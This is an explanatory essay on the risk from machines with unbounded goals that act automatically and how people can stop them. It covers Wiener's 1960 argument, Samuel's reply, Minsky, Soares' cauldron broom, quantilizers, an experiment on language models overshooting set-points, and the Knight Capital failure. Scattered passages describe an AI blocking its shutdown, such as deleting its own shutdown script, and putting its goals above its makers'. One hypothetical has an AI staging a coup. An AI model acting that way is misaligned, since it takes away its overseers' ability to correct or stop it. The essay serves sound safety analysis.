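# Unbounded, automatic, goal-directed machines and the human ability to stop them

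## The claim and where it comes from

One of the oldest arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is that a machine may do serious harm if it pursues a goal with no natural end, acts without waiting for anyone's approval, finds ways around obstacles, and cannot be stopped when it goes wrong. The best-known early statement of this argument is by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Later researchers have expressed parts of it mathematically and, in the past few years, tested parts of it in experiments on working systems.

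The claim is that a machine is dangerous when it meets three conditions and people have no working way to stop it. First, its goal is unbounded, meaning that more action always counts as some improvement and the work never counts as finished, as with "as many bottles as possible". Second, it acts automatically, so no person approves each step before it happens. Third, it is goal-directed, meaning that it chooses its actions for their expected effect on some outcome and changes them when an obstacle appears. A dishwasher is automatic but not goal-directed, since it will not look for another tap if the water fails. Each of these features is common and mostly harmless on its own. On this account the danger comes from the combination, so removing any one of the features, or adding a working stop, should help.

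People can fail to stop a machine in three ways. They can act too late, when the harm is already complete or irreversible. The machine can prevent, delay or ignore the shutdown, as a program does when it deletes its own shutdown script, whether or not it has a motive. Or there may be nobody who can stop it, because nobody has access to the switch, knows the command or has the authority to give it. These failures need different remedies, and writers on the subject have often had only one of the failures in mind.

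### Agents, objectives and rewards

In AI research an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them: a chess program, a warehouse robot, a person. Its objective is the standard by which its actions count as better or worse. In the textbook version the objective is a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. That is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

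EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a delivery robot scores one point per parcel. A short route gives it a 90 per cent chance of delivering ten parcels and a 10 per cent chance of delivering none, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. A longer route delivers eight parcels for certain and scores 8. The robot takes the short route, even if it crosses a playground, because its utility function counts only parcels.

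Programmers can also let a machine find out for itself which actions score well. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that the actions that brought more reward become more likely. The idea predates today's techniques. In *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface is dated 1963, Wiener defined a learning system as one that adjusts how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones so as to do better by some "criterion of merit". He described a game-playing machine that gives each legal move a figure of merit and plays the move with the highest figure.

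Many of today's AI agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a task in ordinary words and produces text. The surrounding software treats some of that text as commands, such as running code, opening a page or sending a message, and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces the next step. The loop ends when the model produces text marking the task as finished, or when a time limit or a person stops it. Such an agent contains no utility function that anyone could read. Its behaviour comes partly from training, which usually includes reinforcement learning, and partly from the written instruction. People have to find out how goal-directed it is by watching what it does when it runs into an obstacle.

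### Wiener's argument of 1960

Wiener was professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His book *Cybernetics*, published some 13 years earlier, had treated control and communication in living organisms and machines as one subject. The 1960 paper, published in *Science*, grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. In it, he began by entirely rejecting the belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He wrote that people take this belief to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can interfere with it or change its policy whenever they like. Wiener thought, for a reason to do with time, that the second idea did not follow from the first.

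Wiener granted that people may never build a machine whose behaviour they could not understand sooner or later. But understanding it can take years or generations, and by then the machine has finished its task and criticism cannot prevent anything. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before his reaction can take effect. The argument applies even if machines are not cleverer than people, because a machine that is only faster and more precise over a limited range can act before its operators can stop it. Wiener himself expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time.

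Wiener's evidence came from a program that played checkers at IBM. The simplest game-playing machine rates moves by fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, so an opponent soon learns its habits. A learning machine periodically reviews the record of past games and works out which weights would have fitted best with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such machines could clearly beat their programmer. They were still clumsy in the end game because they used the same strategy throughout, and they could only reweight factors they had been given. But the programmer no longer effectively understood many of the steps by which the machine reached its moves. Wiener argued that people who lack this understanding are badly placed to foresee side effects outside the game while there is still time to act.

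Checkers by itself is weak evidence of danger, since the game ends and has no effects beyond the board. Wiener therefore turned to nuclear war, where he thought it quite possible that learning machines would come to control the pushing of the button. Programmers would have to train such a machine on a war game, since they couldn't use real nuclear wars. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points in a war that the country did not survive. The first real test of this wrong objective would be a nuclear war, after which it would be too late to correct it.

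The centre of the paper is a point about what control consists of. "Human action is a feedback action", Wiener wrote: people act, see what happens and correct themselves. To avert a disaster they need some action that would change the machine's course, and they also need the information that would tell them to take it. He borrowed a comparison from medicine. A paralysed patient cannot move. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but receives no report of where his limbs are, and he cannot stand up either. An operator who has a perfect off switch and no timely information is in the second patient's position. Put roughly, a stop works only if

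time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time until the harm is past undoing

and a better switch shortens only the third term on the left.

The paper then gives two illustrations, which show different gaps. In one, the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away, and the broom has nearly drowned him by the time the master returns. The boy can see that something is wrong, but he doesn't know the spell that stops the broom. Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to search his master's books for it, he might have drowned first. The master could have stopped the broom, but he was out of the house. The fable therefore illustrates a stop that nobody present can make at least as much as a stop that comes too late.

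The other illustration is a bottle factory whose program aims at maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles because he learns too late that he should have halted production six months earlier. He could have stopped the line on any day of those six months, and nothing in the factory opposed him. The machinery was slow compared with a car heading for a wall, but fast compared with the reports that reached him. The factory is not goal-directed in the full sense, since it overcomes no obstacles, but an unbounded target, automatic operation and poor information are enough to ruin him. At the end of the paper, Wiener generalised that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster.

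In one passage Wiener comes close to describing a machine that outwits its owner. He wrote that people want a slave to be intelligent, so as to be useful, but also subservient, and that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." A Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, he thought, must often have directed his master instead of obeying him. As machines work at a higher level, Wiener continued, the dominance of machines that the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in the nineteenth century comes nearer.

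This part of the paper has the least support. A human slave has wishes of his own from the start, but Wiener gives no reason why a machine should acquire any. He also doesn't describe a machine that blocks its own shutdown. Researchers now discuss whether a very capable machine could still accept correction under the name "corrigibility".

The conclusion of the main argument does not depend on the slave. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

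1. People use a machine to achieve a purpose of theirs, and the machine works towards the purpose they put into it.
2. The two purposes may differ, because people and machines are foreign to each other and communication between them is incomplete.
3. Some machines act so fast, and with such irrevocable effects, that people lack the data to intervene before the action is complete.
4. With such a machine, an error in the purpose runs through to its result.
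5. Anyone who starts such a machine therefore has to be quite sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener added that the machine's purpose should not be "merely a colorful imitation" of the real one. He required certainty about the purpose only where nobody can interrupt the machine, so one can equally read him as saying that people who cannot be certain of the purpose should not start a machine they cannot interrupt.

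A correct purpose and a working stop are partial substitutes. If *p* is the chance that the purpose is wrong and *q* is the chance that the stop fails when it is, the chance of an uninterrupted failure is *p* × *q*. A purpose with a 20 per cent chance of error and a stop that fails 5 per cent of the time give a 1 per cent chance of uninterrupted failure, the same as a purpose with a 1 per cent chance of error and no stop. Much later work focuses on stopping machines because nobody knows how to write down a purpose with anything like 99 per cent confidence that it is correct, and a reliable stop would reduce the need to do so.

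The substitution is only partial because the two numbers are not independent. People notice a grossly wrong purpose early and have every reason to intervene, but a colourful imitation looks right for a long time, so nobody tries to stop the machine. *q* is therefore high in the cases that careful drafting was most likely to miss. The bottle factory is one such case, because a factory that makes plenty of bottles appears to be doing well. Stopping the machine also doesn't undo the damage it has already done.

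Of the three ways a stop can fail, Wiener wrote almost entirely about the stop that comes too late, which he attributed to speed and missing information. His case is easier to accept than many later ones because it requires no theory of machine motives. It also leaves room for a remedy, since on his account slower machines or better instruments would restore control. Neither would help much against a machine that worked to keep itself running.

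### Turing's switch and Samuel's reply

The obvious answer is to cut the power, which the mathematician Alan Turing had mentioned nine years earlier in a talk for BBC radio, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951). Turing asked what would become of people if machines came to think more intelligently than they do. He thought that even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel greatly humbled. His subject was injured pride, so he granted the switch for the sake of argument and gave no reason to expect that it would work or fail. But the word "strategic" implies that somebody has to know when to cut the power, and Wiener said people might not know that.

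Another part of the same talk bears more directly on Wiener's question. Ada Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) shows that three speakers in the series viewed her statement differently. The physicist Douglas Hartree accepted it, saying that the machine carries out its instructions literally and blindly. The mathematician Max Newman had reservations, because a program of moderate length can set off calculations whose course even its author cannot predict. Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order, but rejected what people usually take this to imply. He said people can give an order without knowing its consequences, much as they can plant a seed without understanding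 how it germinates.

The dispute resumed in 1960. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program that Wiener cited as his example of a machine that learns, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September, four months after Wiener's paper appeared. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, an article dismissive of such warnings, old and new, quotes that sentence with the aside "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel argued that the intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Two years later, the abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial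 Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

Samuel's reply had considerable merit. Wiener had invited it by writing about genies and machines dominating people. Samuel was right that a computer of 1960 had no wishes, and that talking about its intentions can obscure the role of the person who wrote the program. He kept to this view. In drafts for a review of one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) complained that people who followed Wiener's later arguments were "flaying the computer for man's failings", and judged that Wiener's fears had turned out to be largely unjustified while the computer had contributed a great deal to human progress.

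Showing that machines lack a will, however, does not refute the 1960 argument, because none of its five steps mentions a will. The steps require a machine that does exactly what somebody told it to do, a mistake in the instruction, and no chance to correct the mistake in time. Wiener had taken this position long before. In a newspaper article he drafted in 1949, which Pessimists Archive quotes, he predicted that machines would do what people actually ask them to do, and "not what we ought to ask them to do." Samuel himself quotes Wiener's 1952 view that the danger from the machine was not an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and comments that the conclusion still holds. The two men therefore largely agreed on the nature of the machine. They disagreed about how much harm a human mistake can do once a fast machine is carrying it out.

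Samuel's idea of "putting in" also covers less than it seems to. He put a set of factors and a procedure for finding good weights into the checkers program, and the program found the weights by playing. In that sense everything did come from the programmer, but he could not have listed it all beforehand. This is Turing's distinction between giving an order and knowing what will follow from it. The gap is far wider with current systems, since developers choose a training procedure and nobody writes down most of the resulting behaviour as rules.

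Samuel conceded more than he appears to have noticed when he allowed for "subsidiary intentions." If a machine can derive intermediate aims from the one it was given, some of them, possibly including staying switched on, may be aims its programmer never considered and would have forbidden.

Samuel's appeal to the record carries some weight, but not against the conditional claim. By his own account in 1981, people had still not fully achieved the automatic factory. The computers of those decades mostly stored and processed information for people who could read the output and decide what to do. Two decades without a disaster from such interruptible machines are therefore weak evidence about machines that people cannot interrupt.

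### Programs that increase their own power

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky took Wiener's argument a step further. In his afterword to a science-fiction novel, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, Minsky (1984) expected that programmers would one day stop writing out procedures and just express their intentions, leaving very large programs to work out the means. He saw serious risks in this. The more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the greater the risk that they won't realize it has misread their goals, "perhaps until it is too late to turn back". This part of the argument, including the comparison to the sorcerer's apprentice, repeats Wiener's.

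Minsky also doubted that people have clear purposes to give a machine. He thought people deceive themselves when they believe they know what they want and merely cannot put it into words, because they do not have a set of pure, unmixed wishes waiting for better expression. If he is right, nobody can fully meet the demand in Wiener's conclusion, because people cannot be quite sure that a machine has the purpose they really desire when the desire itself is unsettled. Much then depends on being able to stop the machine and think again.

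Minsky's "ultimate risk" also threatens the human ability to stop a machine. It arises when people design goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful through learning and self-evolution. He thought people would be tempted to build them for the power and to save themselves the effort of working out what they want. Then "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for the programs to put their own goals ahead of their makers'. Wiener's factory owner could have shut down his line on any morning if he had known he needed to. The owner of a program like Minsky's might know and still be unable to stop it, because it grows more capable as it runs and its goals compete with his.

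He offers little evidence for this last step. His examples are fictional computers, including HAL, which decides in Arthur C. Clarke's story that its makers cannot properly appreciate the mission they have given it. He also does not explain how a careless design would lead to rival goals, or why a program with such goals would hold on to its position. The later thesis of instrumental convergence is an attempt to explain part of this. It holds that the same means, such as continuing to operate, serve many different goals.

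## Goals that never count as finished

Wiener's bottle factory was instructed to make as many bottles as possible. Ordering a fixed number instead, so that the agent would have nothing left to do after making, say, 10,000 bottles, is only a partial fix. A goal can be open-ended in several ways, and a fixed number removes only one of them.

### Four meanings of "unbounded"

In the plainest sense, an unbounded goal is a utility function with no upper limit, such as one point per bottle. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of essays on psychology, calls it "silly but canonical". Even with no hostility towards people, the system turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, because any other use of that matter would leave fewer of them.

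A goal can also lack a time limit. "Have the cauldron full at noon" ends at noon, while "keep the cauldron full" never ends. Or it can lack a limit on resources, so the task ends but the agent may use any amount of water, money or computing power to complete it. Least obviously, an agent may have a limited goal but maximise the *probability* of reaching it. Because it can approach certainty without ever reaching it, one more precaution may always help.

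Even a goal that is bounded in the mathematical sense, with a ceiling on its utility, can never count as finished if more work always adds some utility. If *n* bottles are worth *n*/(*n* + 1), the total never reaches 1, but every bottle still increases it. The tenth raises it from 0.900 to 0.909.

### Filling one cauldron

The standard example of the probability problem comes from *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017). Soares gave this talk at Google as executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to direct very capable AI systems towards intended goals. He rewrote the story of the sorcerer's apprentice as a computer program. The broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and the program searches for an action with a high expected utility.

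As Soares points out, this goal looks modest. The broom earns nothing for extra buckets, so the program has no direct reason to overfill. But the expected utility of a goal worth either 1 or 0 is just the probability of success:

EU = P(full) × 1 + P(not full) × 0 = P(full)

Suppose that filling the cauldron once gives a 0.99 chance that it is full. The cauldron might leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Suppose also that each further precaution, such as fetching another pail or checking for cracks, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. After *k* precautions, the chance that it is full is 1 − 0.01 × 0.1^*k*. The last column of the table shows what happens when each precaution also lowers the broom's utility by 0.001.

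| Further precautions | Chance that the cauldron is full | Gain from the latest precaution | Expected utility after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9979 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 0.99699 |

Without the cost, the score rises with every row, so a program that always takes the best available action continues as long as it can find a precaution that helps. With the cost included, the broom takes the first precaution, because the gain of 0.009 exceeds the cost. It then stops at 99.9 per cent, because the second precaution would gain only 0.0009, which is less than the cost. The cost need not be exact, since the broom would still stop after three precautions if the cost were 100 times smaller.

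What the penalty covers matters more. A broom penalized only for its own actions can start a second broom for the penalty of one action, and nothing the second broom does is penalized. The number of actions is also a poor measure of what people care about. Soares gave a fuller version of the apprentice's own utility function, with −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 for a death and +0.2 if the result is funny. Under that function, a precaution that adds 0.0009 to the chance of a full cauldron but brings a 1-in-1,000 risk of a flood loses 0.01, over ten times what it gains. The broom's function has no penalty for flooding, so it counts only the gain.

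Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system optimising for some variables will often push the ones left out of its objective to extreme values. Leaving out a variable does little harm if the broom stops after filling the cauldron once, because the ordinary way to do that rarely kills anyone. It becomes dangerous once the program has used up the ordinary options and is still searching.

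A careful designer could spot the mistake in the paperclip machine by rereading its specification, because somebody has to ask for unlimited paperclips. The broom's flaw is harder to spot this way, because the apprentice wrote a limited goal and the open-ended behaviour came from the decision rule. However, the broom's gains shrink so quickly that almost any penalty for continuing would end its work. The billionth paperclip is worth exactly as much as the first, so if a fixed penalty per paperclip is low enough for the machine to make one, it is low enough for the machine to go on for ever.

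Designers can also introduce a maximiser by accident. Soares gives the example of a large system that has a limited overall task but contains a component that optimises something such as memory usage. If nobody has checked whether that component is itself a resourceful, open-ended optimiser, the limited overall task may offer little protection.

### Limits that designers could add

An agent could *satisfice*, which means accepting any action whose expected utility clears a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the broom could fill the cauldron once and stop. It could also flood the workshop, since that clears 0.95 and the rule does not favour the modest option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, because maximising is an extremely effective way of clearing a threshold. In practice, the result would depend largely on the order in which the program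 considers its options. If it starts with simple plans, it would probably choose to fill the cauldron once, but the threshold does not guarantee this.

A set-point goal, like a thermostat's, penalises excess as well as shortfall. If the broom loses a point for every centimetre the water is above or below the target level, a flood counts as a failure. This deals with the paperclip problem, but the broom can still keep trying to become more certain that the level is right. It can always measure again, or stand guard in case somebody knocks the cauldron over. Designers can add a dead band, a range around the target within which deviations don't count, but there will still be some small chance of the water leaving that range, which the broom can keep trying to reduce.

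The set-point also has to apply to the right quantity. Slime Mold Time Mold warn against controlling a rate of growth, and give the example of a greenhouse system that has to double the number of plants every week. That system can hold its set-point perfectly while 100 plants become more than 100 billion in 30 weeks.

Deadlines help in a different way, by giving an agent less reason to care about the distant future. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a critique of the usual argument for catastrophe, observes that an agent has a reason to transform the world only if it gives enough weight to distant outcomes. A chess player who mainly cares about the current game, with the clock running, would be foolish to leave to raise money for training. It adds that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so there may be little commercial demand for machines that do.

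The protection depends on how much an agent can acquire before its deadline, and here Wiener's point about speed returns. A program that can rent a thousand computers in a minute is not in the chess player's position. An agent that values nothing after Friday also has no reason to avoid damage that appears on Saturday. Budgets have a similar weakness if they exist only as a term in the agent's goal, since the agent then gains by finding resources that the term does not count. A spending cap that a bank enforces is sturdier. (Making an agent indifferent to how long it runs is a separate proposal.)

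Another family of proposals subtracts a penalty for side effects:

score = task utility − λ × (amount of change to the world)

where λ sets how heavily change counts. Let filling the cauldron count as 1 unit of change and flooding the workshop as 10 more. With λ at 0.05, a plain filling scores 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94, while a near-certain filling with a flood scores about 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, so the broom leaves the floor dry. With λ at 2, even the plain filling scores −1.01, and the broom does best by doing nothing.

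Designers can tune λ by trial and error, at least where the trials are harmless. Deciding what counts as change is harder. A measure that includes wet floors but leaves out noise puts no penalty on noise, so Russell's problem recurs, this time in the penalty rather than the goal. In his notes, Soares distinguishes such impact measures from two other things people want when they ask for moderation, "mild optimization" (not trying too hard) and "conservatism" (avoiding absurd strategies). A broom could satisfy any one of these three aims and violate the other two.

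### Quantilizers

The most precise of these proposals is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed at MIRI. It needs a base distribution, γ, that gives the probability of each action under ordinary behaviour, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* (measured by probability under γ), and picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to γ.

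Suppose *q* = 0.01 and people might carry out a task in 10,000 equally likely ways. The quantilizer keeps the best 100 and picks one at random. One of the 10,000 might be a disaster that scores well enough to be kept, such as a trading strategy that makes a fortune by crashing the market. An ordinary person would choose it once in 10,000 times and the quantilizer once in 100. A maximiser would choose it every time if it had the top score.

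The general guarantee follows from the same arithmetic. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under γ, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour

At *q* = 0.1 the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the ordinary expected cost, and at *q* = 0.01 at most 100 times. If a disaster costing £1 million happens once in 10,000 ordinary attempts, the ordinary expected cost is £100, and the quantilizer's at *q* = 0.01 is at most £10,000. The bound holds even if nobody has listed the possible disasters beforehand, which is a major advantage over a side-effect penalty. MIRI also reports Taylor's result that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep costs low in this sense.

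The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe γ is. If ordinary behaviour carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, a bound of 100 times that risk is 100 per cent, which rules nothing out. MIRI also hoped that a quantilizer would not build a maximiser, as a satisficer might, because doing so would be bizarre by the standard of γ. But handing a task to an AI agent, which was unusual in 2015, is now routine, so a γ drawn from present behaviour would include it.

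Repeated decisions cause further problems. Over two successive decisions at *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer can make a particular pair of actions 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as before, and a harmful plan may consist of many individually ordinary steps. MIRI notes that Taylor herself showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes a form of independence between harms that a plan made of innocent-looking steps might well violate.

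*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model, a program that has learned to produce examples like those in its training data. Among present systems, a language model that has only learned to predict human text is a rough stand-in for γ. Further training by reward moves it away from ordinary human behaviour, and no fixed 1/*q* limits how far.

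### Animals, people and other things that stop

The cauldron argument depends on an agent that acts on every positive expected gain, however tiny, and nothing familiar behaves like that. A dog lies down after it has eaten, and a builder who finishes a house hands over the keys instead of continuing to work to make it more certain that the house is finished.

Slime Mold Time Mold object that nobody has shown a maximising intelligence is even possible, because all known intelligence works differently. In their account, people and animals track several error signals, such as hunger and cold, and act to bring each one towards zero. When all the errors are near zero, as on a warm beach with a drink in hand, the creature is mostly content to do nothing. They recommend building machines that work the same way. Control systems do fail, by overreacting, oscillating, ceasing to correct errors or exploding,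 but engineers have long experience with them in cruise control, satellites and nuclear plants.

AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that exact utility maximisation would require more computation than any physical system can do. Every real goal-directed system is therefore at best a "pseudo-agent", which pushes towards an outcome in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to achieve it. Such systems could range from a thermostat to one that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Buyers may well prefer something in between, because a machine that thoroughly pursues a slightly wrong goal is a bad product. AI Impacts compares them to employers, who often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

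The usual reply is that even a limited goal can give an agent reason to acquire power, since more resources make it easier to achieve the goal and preserve the result. Slime Mold Time Mold observe in response that dogs, deer, squid and people do not spend every idle moment gathering resources, and seem to want power mainly when they lack the means to meet a present need.

That is good evidence against the claim that nothing with a goal ever stops, but much weaker evidence about how machines will behave. Animals tire, have many competing needs and can do little to prepare for next year. When they can prepare, they often do. Squirrels store food, and people build up pensions and armies.

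The essay's example is also less reassuring than intended. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that a postal AI that minimises delivery time might stage a coup to prevent anyone from sending parcels, then go to sleep. A commenter replied that it might just as well seize as much matter as possible, so that nothing like a parcel could ever be sent again. Like the cauldron broom, the commenter's machine has a limited goal but pursues certainty endlessly. Even if the essay is right, the machine would go to sleep only after staging the coup.

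The two sides disagree about whether the systems that companies actually train will act on very small expected gains, and neither formulas nor comparisons with squirrels can settle this.

### Whether language models can hold a set-point

Most writing on runaway maximisers was about reinforcement-learning agents. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta tested whether the problem also affects large language models (LLMs). The full account is in *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026). Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each did four simple tasks in plain text, with 10 runs of 100 steps per task. At every step the model saw the whole history of its actions and rewards and replied only with numbers.

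In the simplest set-point task, each model chose how many potatoes to consume to keep an internal level near a target. The level also changed randomly by between −5 and +3 at each step. The model earned one point per unit consumed, and lost ten points per unit of deviation when the level was more than 10 away from the target. Both models mostly succeeded, and had no difficulty answering zero and waiting when the level was too high.

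The second task had two such levels, each with a target of 100, and the models often failed although the levels were independent. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second level after it had passed its target, and finished 227 above it. In another, from step 31, it consumed 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and so on with a few interruptions, up to 325 at step 99. The second level ended 10,978 above its target. Throughout the published rows of that run, the model kept the first level within 10 of its target.

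A third task had no set-point. At each step, the model split at most 10 units between two stocks, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units evenly at first, but from step 11 it put everything into the first stock, which ended at 1,076 while the second ended at 154. Results improved when Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a sentence to the instructions saying that balance was beneficial, but GPT-4o mini still ended one run with stocks of 125 and 1,105.

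Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the failures "systematically resemble runaway optimisers". The pattern of behaviour was similar, but the models were not maximising their rewards. Under the published scoring rule, consuming 325 units at step 99 earned 325 points and incurred a penalty of about 110,000. In the last step of the Claude run, adding 10 units to the full stock earned about 0.9 points, while adding them to the neglected stock would have earned about 6.3. The imbalance penalty in that step was 460.

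Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations but don't claim to know the mechanism. The models may default to treating more as better, or they may treat several rewards as if they simply added up, which favours putting everything into one. Long repetitive sessions may also disturb their internal state. Or the models may be continuing the pattern of their own recent answers. This last explanation seems to fit the accelerating run best, since a text predictor would continue from 15 with 20, 25, 30.

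The fourth task, harvesting a crop that regrows, supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o mini settled into taking 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation while the crop stood at its maximum of 20. Under the published growth rule, it could have taken 5 at every step indefinitely, so in this task the repetition led it to take too little.

If pattern-copying is the cause, these runs are closer to Wiener's bottle factory than to the broom. The behaviour is unbounded and automatic but barely goal-directed. A model stuck in a sequence of numbers is not working around obstacles, so an alarm on the level would catch it. The evidence is thin. Both models date from 2024. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the published runs to illustrate kinds of failure, and they give no overall failure rate. They also leave open how the results carry over to reasoning models, which are trained more heavily with reinforcement learning.

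Other agents stop too early. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks in three simulated environments, found that when language models could choose when to submit their results, some submitted too early and others too late. The benchmark therefore also included tests with a fixed number of steps for every model.

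## Action without a person's approval

An unbounded goal does little damage if a person has to approve each step towards it. The sorcerer's apprentice could have prevented the flood if the broom had needed his permission for every pail. Automatic action removes that check. The remaining protection depends on what people still have to do and how much time they have to do it.

Lawyers and engineers describe a person's part in an automated process by its place relative to a "loop", the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on the US Department of Defense's use of AI, gives the usual meanings: a human "in the loop" is directly involved, one "on the loop" oversees an otherwise automated process, and one "out of the loop" is absent. For weapons, DiNapoli quotes the stricter definition in Human Rights Watch's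 *Losing Humanity* (2012), under which an in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command".

| Position | What the person must do | How long the person has | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve the action beforehand | As long as the work can wait | The system does not act |
| On the loop | Notice a mistake and intervene | Until the harm is past undoing | The action goes ahead |
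| Out of the loop | Nothing | No time at all | The action goes ahead |

Inattention delays the work when a person is in the loop, but lets mistakes through when the person is on the loop. Writers sometimes confuse the two roles. Gizmodo, summarising a report on autonomous weapons, describes a controller who monitors a weapon and hits a kill switch if it begins to fail as "in the loop", though by the definitions above that controller is on the loop. Short deadlines also make the distinction less clear. Operators of some systems that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which may be too little time for a real decision.

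### What a delay costs

The report that Gizmodo summarised was *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which Paul Scharre, who had helped to write US military policy on such weapons, produced in 2016 for the think tank CNAS. Scharre's concern was the damage an autonomous weapon could do before a person managed to intervene. The three delays that determine whether a stop comes in time also determine the size of that damage:

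harm before a stop = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)

This formula holds only if harm builds up at a steady rate. If the harm doubles every minute, cutting the delay from ten minutes to five reduces it by a factor of 32 rather than 2. If all the harm comes from a single act, such as deleting the only copy of a database, somebody has to refuse the act beforehand.

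The broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars on 1 August 2012 through an error in its own software, a well-documented case of steady harm. Its trading generally made up about a tenth of the total in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

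Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. In late July a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched the function on. The old function had relied on a counter to tell when it had traded enough shares to complete an order, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing the function again. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server sent small orders without limit because it could not detect when it had traded the fixed number of shares each customer had asked for.

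From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about 3.5 billion dollars in 80 stocks, and had sold about 3.15 billion dollars' worth of 74 others that it did not own. Dividing the eventual loss by the time gives

460 million dollars ÷ 45 minutes ≈ 10 million dollars per minute

This is an average, since Knight realised the loss on the whole accumulated position.

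Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, but most of the 45 minutes went to deciding what to do, while the firm lost about 10 million dollars a minute. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy, and they could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians tried to find and repair the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run the old function as well.

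Knight could also have noticed the problem before any harm began. Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the disabled function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The account had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about 2.5 million dollars a second, so an automatic block at the limit would have stopped the orders after about one second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

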